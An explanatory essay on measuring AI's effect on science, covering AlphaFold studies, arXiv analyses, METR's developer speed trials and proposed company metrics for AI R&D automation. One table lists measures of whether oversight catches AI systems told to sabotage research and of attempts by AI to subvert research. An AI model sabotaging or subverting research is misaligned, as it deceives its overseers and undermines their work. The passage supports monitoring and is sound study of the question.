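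AlphaFold comes closer to meeting these conditions than most AI tools, because its predictions arrived suddenly and surprised biologists. In July 2021 researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. Hill and Stein examined about 570,000 well-documented proteins, 8 percent of which already had a structure from experiments. Biologists learned little from AlphaFold about these, so they served as the comparison group. Basic research on the other proteins rose 15 to 40 percent relative to this group, and papers about them were much more likely to cite AlphaFold. Early drug research showed no such increase, though that estimate is noisy.

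A relative rise doesn't mean there was more research in total. Suppose each group of proteins received 100 papers a year, and ten papers then moved from the solved proteins to the unsolved ones. The solved proteins would have 90 papers and the unsolved ones 110, a relative rise of 22 percent with no change in the total. Hill and Stein therefore describe a shift in the direction of research. They also found that laboratories were solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before.

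Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied the same event but compared proteins by how well AlphaFold predicted them. For proteins fully covered by usable predictions, laboratories deposited 41 percent more experimental structures. This could be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total if laboratories moved their experiments from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. But Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian in which structural biologists moved away from well-predicted proteins. Researchers disagree about AlphaFold's effect even though it had a known release date and one clear task. The effect of chatbots will be much harder to isolate, because they spread gradually and help with almost everything.

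### Other causes of a rise

Many things besides AI can raise a count, and some of them leave recognisable traces.

| Other cause | What it does to the record | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| More money or people | Raises discoveries without making research more productive | Report discoveries per researcher and per dollar, including spending on AI |
| Larger teams | Puts each author's name on more papers | Divide the credit for each paper among its authors |
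| Changed disclosure | Raises the number of discoveries credited to AI | Track the total, credited or not |
| Faster publication | Moves future results into the present | Date each result by when the team obtained it |

Faster publication can cause a large but temporary rise in the number of published results. If the delay between a result and its publication fell from 18 months to six over one year, journals would publish two years' worth of results in that year. The count would then return to normal, so the rise would look much like the burst after a new AI model arrives.

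Brand, whose arXiv analysis found little beyond growth in papers about AI, also examined the full text of some 70,000 papers. More than 40 percent of the computer science papers he sampled mentioned language models or a related term, but that isn't evidence that AI helped write them or make a discovery. Authors new to arXiv, who might be expected to use AI most, were no more productive than newcomers in earlier years. The share of papers that linked to their code kept rising but didn't jump after ChatGPT's release.

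Brand also tested whether mathematicians were using AI to check their work. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs from different years. The model didn't need to catch every error, because Brand was testing only whether authors had already removed the ones an AI could catch. If anything, it found more errors in proofs from 2025 than in earlier ones, including simple algebra mistakes. Brand suggests that researchers may have been slow to adopt the tools, and concedes that most of the gains may have been in private laboratories.

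Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, reached a similar conclusion from 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Apart from changes in the use of some words, most trends continued after 2022. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike much faster after 2022, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI, but most of the extra similarity came from the growing use of standard passages about licences, open data and authors' roles. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such terms, the trend was much closer to those in physics and mathematics, which were flat. They did find faster growth in the size of computer science teams in Asia.

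Neither study can rule out an acceleration in major discoveries. A discovery as important as CRISPR may be reported in a paper with no more tables or theorems than usual, and a few dozen such papers would not be noticeable among 2.5 million. Most of the data also predate the results of 2026, including the sharp rise in combinatorics papers by July.

### Why scientists' own estimates are weak evidence

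Scientists who are asked how much AI has sped them up can only estimate, because they never see how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it.

METR measured both the actual and the perceived effect of AI on working speed in a trial with experienced open-source software developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent, yet the developers believed that AI had shortened them by 20 percent.

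The trial shows that self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hinders, but its 19 percent figure is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) described a second trial that began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect.

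METR considers even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some developers declined to take part at all, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured.

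Self-reports overstated the benefit in the first trial, and the second trial probably understated it. The seven hours a week that scientists reported saving in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues could therefore be badly wrong. METR suggests giving people fixed tasks, running shorter and better-paid trials, or assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI. Researchers studying scientists would also have to follow their work for years, because saving time on a task doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries.

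### AI research and company secrets

AI companies could measure AI's effect on their own research better than outsiders could, because they know their staff numbers, computing power and internal results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, which also cover whether people can still supervise the work.

| Where the data come from | What the company would measure |
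|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; the scores of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often oversight catches an AI that testers have told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the computing power needed to reach a fixed score |
| Surveys | Staff reports of AI use and speed-ups; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
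| Company-wide figures | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

Most of these measures show how much AI is doing, not how much it speeds up research. Computing's share of spending would rise if AI replaced staff, for example, but also if chips became more expensive. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score is closer to a measure of progress. If it halves in a year, methods have become twice as efficient, which a company can't achieve just by buying more chips. But people, rather than AI, could have found the improvements, so the company would need to look at this measure alongside the others. Chan and colleagues likewise say the measures work best in combination.

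Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress has begun to sustain itself, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stopped growing. They estimate that this would require AI research productivity to rise by at least 15 percent for each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent, and they think it has been rising. The 9 percent estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so it may share the faults of other self-reports. They ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

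Without such data, research could appear to slow down while it is speeding up. Suppose companies make 100 advances a year and publish half of them. If AI doubles the number of advances but companies publish only a fifth, the number published falls from 50 to 40.

Chan and colleagues rate some of their measures as commercially sensitive, and suggest that governments collect these confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Companies could also log every advance when they make it, recording the date, the people and computing power involved, and what AI did. To protect their secrets, they could give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the log straight away and publish the log itself a few years later. The log should include advances made without AI, so that readers can follow the total as well as AI's share.
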